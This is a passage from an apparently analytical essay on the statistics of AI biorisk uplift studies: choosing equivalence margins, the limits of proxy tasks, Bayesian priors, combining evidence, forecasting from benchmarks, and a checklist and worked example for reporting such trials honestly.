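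A fivefold margin is only an example, but it would be lenient. In the invented calculation used earlier to set a margin, 200 people a year were expected to die without the model, so a fivefold increase would add 800 deaths a year. The Active Site trial easily excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling, so the verdict would depend on the margin chosen.

Vaccaro and colleagues also propose treating U as infinite, and giving the model the highest level of scrutiny, when people cannot do the task without AI. But a small study can record no unaided successes by chance, even if some people could do the task. If 6.6% of people would succeed unaided, a comparison group of 20 has a 26% chance of having no successes. One success with AI against none without it would then give an infinite ratio and a one-sided p-value of 0.5.

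Protected registration is the most useful of the five recommendations for developers who say they cannot publish their reasoning. For example, a safety institute could confidentially examine how Anthropic derived its 2.8-fold and fivefold thresholds and confirm that the company set them before seeing any results.

### Cost, delay and missing margins

The most obvious objection is that developers release new models every few months, and a trial like Active Site's is too slow and expensive to repeat for each one. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this and would reserve human trials for spot checks and for models that cheaper tests flag.

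An outdated study can still justify safeguards, but it can seldom justify removing them. If an older model already raises success beyond the margin, a more capable successor with the same safeguards probably does too. A finding that the older model was within the margin is much weaker evidence that its successor is too.

The lack of an agreed margin is a problem for any method that ends in a decision. Vaccaro and colleagues want regulators to set the thresholds that trigger a review. Until regulators do, researchers can at least publish the largest increase that their data do not exclude, as Ferrara did for AI introspection.

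### Proxy tasks and rare disasters

No trial can observe the outcome that matters most, a large-scale biological attack enabled by AI. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare, and no AI-enabled attack on that scale has happened. This record is weak evidence about the current risk because, by the rule of three, three years without an event would exclude only rates above about one a year.

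Researchers therefore have to use proxy tasks, and even a precise result on a proxy can be a poor guide to the real harm. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the publication Transformer that the operational side of an attack is less well understood than the laboratory work that most evaluations test. A model that doesn't help with laboratory work might still help with other parts of an attack.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring each task on features such as complexity, required expertise and time, and using the scores to calculate how similar two tasks are. Researchers would then test whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. The idea is sensible, but its standards are inconsistent. In the main text, a proxy must explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, while the threshold in the appendix is a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%.

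The worked example also relies on values that the researchers assumed for illustration. These values give a proxy with a similarity of 0.78 an 88% chance of being valid, but they would also give a proxy with no similarity to the real task a 68% chance. Researchers would have to replace them with real data, which they can collect only on tasks that are safe to test. Applying the results to a dangerous task would still be an extrapolation.

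### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis can give a decision-maker the probability that the model's effect exceeds the margin, but that probability depends on the prior, which describes how likely different effects seemed before the study. The table shows the results under three priors for the study with 15 successes against 12.

| Belief before the study | Chance of at least a doubling, before | Chance of at least a doubling, after |
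|---|---|---|
| Sceptical: no effect most likely, 95% chance of a ratio between half and double | 2.5% | 1% |
| Open: no effect most likely, 95% chance of a ratio between a quarter and four | 16% | 5.5% |
| Worried: a doubling most likely, with the same spread on the log scale as the open belief | 50% | 13% |

All three people should become less worried, but they may still disagree about what to do. If wrongly releasing the model without safeguards is 20 times as bad as wrongly adding them, safeguards are worth adding when the chance of at least a doubling is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. The sceptic would leave them out and the other two would add them.

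A Bayesian analysis makes the source of the disagreement visible, which a bare "not significant" does not. It also lets a developer choose a convenient prior. Registering the prior in advance and showing the results for several others would limit that. The analysis still needs a margin, because someone has to say how large an increase matters.

### Weight of evidence and forecasts

Romero-Severson and colleagues would replace significance testing with a broader judgement that combines numbers and observations. Regulators do something similar when no single study is decisive, and Anthropic's CB-2 findings are judgements of this kind. The approach uses small studies that would be undetermined on their own.

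The main danger is counting the same evidence twice. Suppose three tests each triple the odds that a model is below a threshold. If the tests are independent, together they multiply the odds by 27. If all three used the same poor prompts, the second and third may add almost nothing to the first. Developers can make these judgements easier to check by stating in advance how much weight they will give each test and which results would change their conclusion.

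Forecasting uplift from benchmark scores, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, would be the fastest method, but their review contains only nine values of U for fitting a regression, from five evaluations with different tasks and scoring. A regression on several benchmarks could fit these values almost perfectly and still predict the next result badly.

A forecast also needs an interval that includes its prediction error. If forecasts of the ratio typically miss by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, a predicted ratio of 1.5 has an upper limit of about 2.9. Because this limit exceeds a margin of 2, the forecast would not clear the model, but it could help a developer decide which models to study first.

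### What to report

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an equivalence test well, though on a different question. It tested whether people contribute differently to a group when they think one member is an AI. The researchers treated differences within five tokens, or 5% of each person's endowment, as negligible, and reported that their 90% interval excluded effects larger than about four tokens. They also disclosed that they had not registered this equivalence test in advance.

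*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) does not calculate power from the observed effect for its null finding, and correctly explains that doing so would only repeat the p-value. The researchers conclude that any true effect is small because the observed one is only 0.027 standard deviations. An interval would have supported that conclusion better. Their figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.28 to 0.23 standard deviations, which readers could compare with the smallest effect they care about.

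A report on an AI uplift study should include:

- the model version, its safeguards and tools, the comparison group's tools and the time allowed
- the margin and its scale, with who set it, when and why
- the planned error rates and sample size, and the baseline rate and true effect behind them
- where and when the researchers registered the study, and every later change to the plan
- the participants' education, relevant experience and familiarity with AI
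- how the researchers chose the task, whether specialists helped, and what connects it to the real harm
- how many people declined, dropped out or broke the rules, and how the analysis counted them
- evidence that the study could have revealed harm, such as a positive control and records of how people used the model
- the raw counts, estimate and 90% interval for every outcome, with the p-value against the margin
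- the verdict, the decision that followed and the reasons for it
- what independent reviewers checked, and whether they could rerun the analysis

*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends disclosing as much about the task's design as security allows. If researchers have to withhold something, they can say what kind of information is missing and who has seen it.

A developer might summarise the study with 15 successes against 12 as follows: "Participants with the model showed no significant uplift (p = 0.54), so it poses no meaningful additional risk." Suppose the participants were biology students who had four weeks for the task, and the developer had registered its margin. A correct version would be:

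> Biology students attempted a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task over four weeks. Of the 120 who had internet search and version 2.1 of the model with its refusals removed, 15 succeeded (12.5%), compared with 12 of the 120 who had internet search alone (10%). The risk ratio was 1.25 (90% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.28). Before recruitment, the developer registered a doubling of the success rate as the smallest unacceptable increase. The study does not rule out a doubling (one-sided p = 0.10) or show that the model increases success, so the added risk is undetermined. The developer will therefore keep the model's biological safeguards in place and limit unrestricted access to vetted researchers while it runs a larger study. These results do not cover experts, longer projects, later versions of the model or the parts of a real attack that the task left out.
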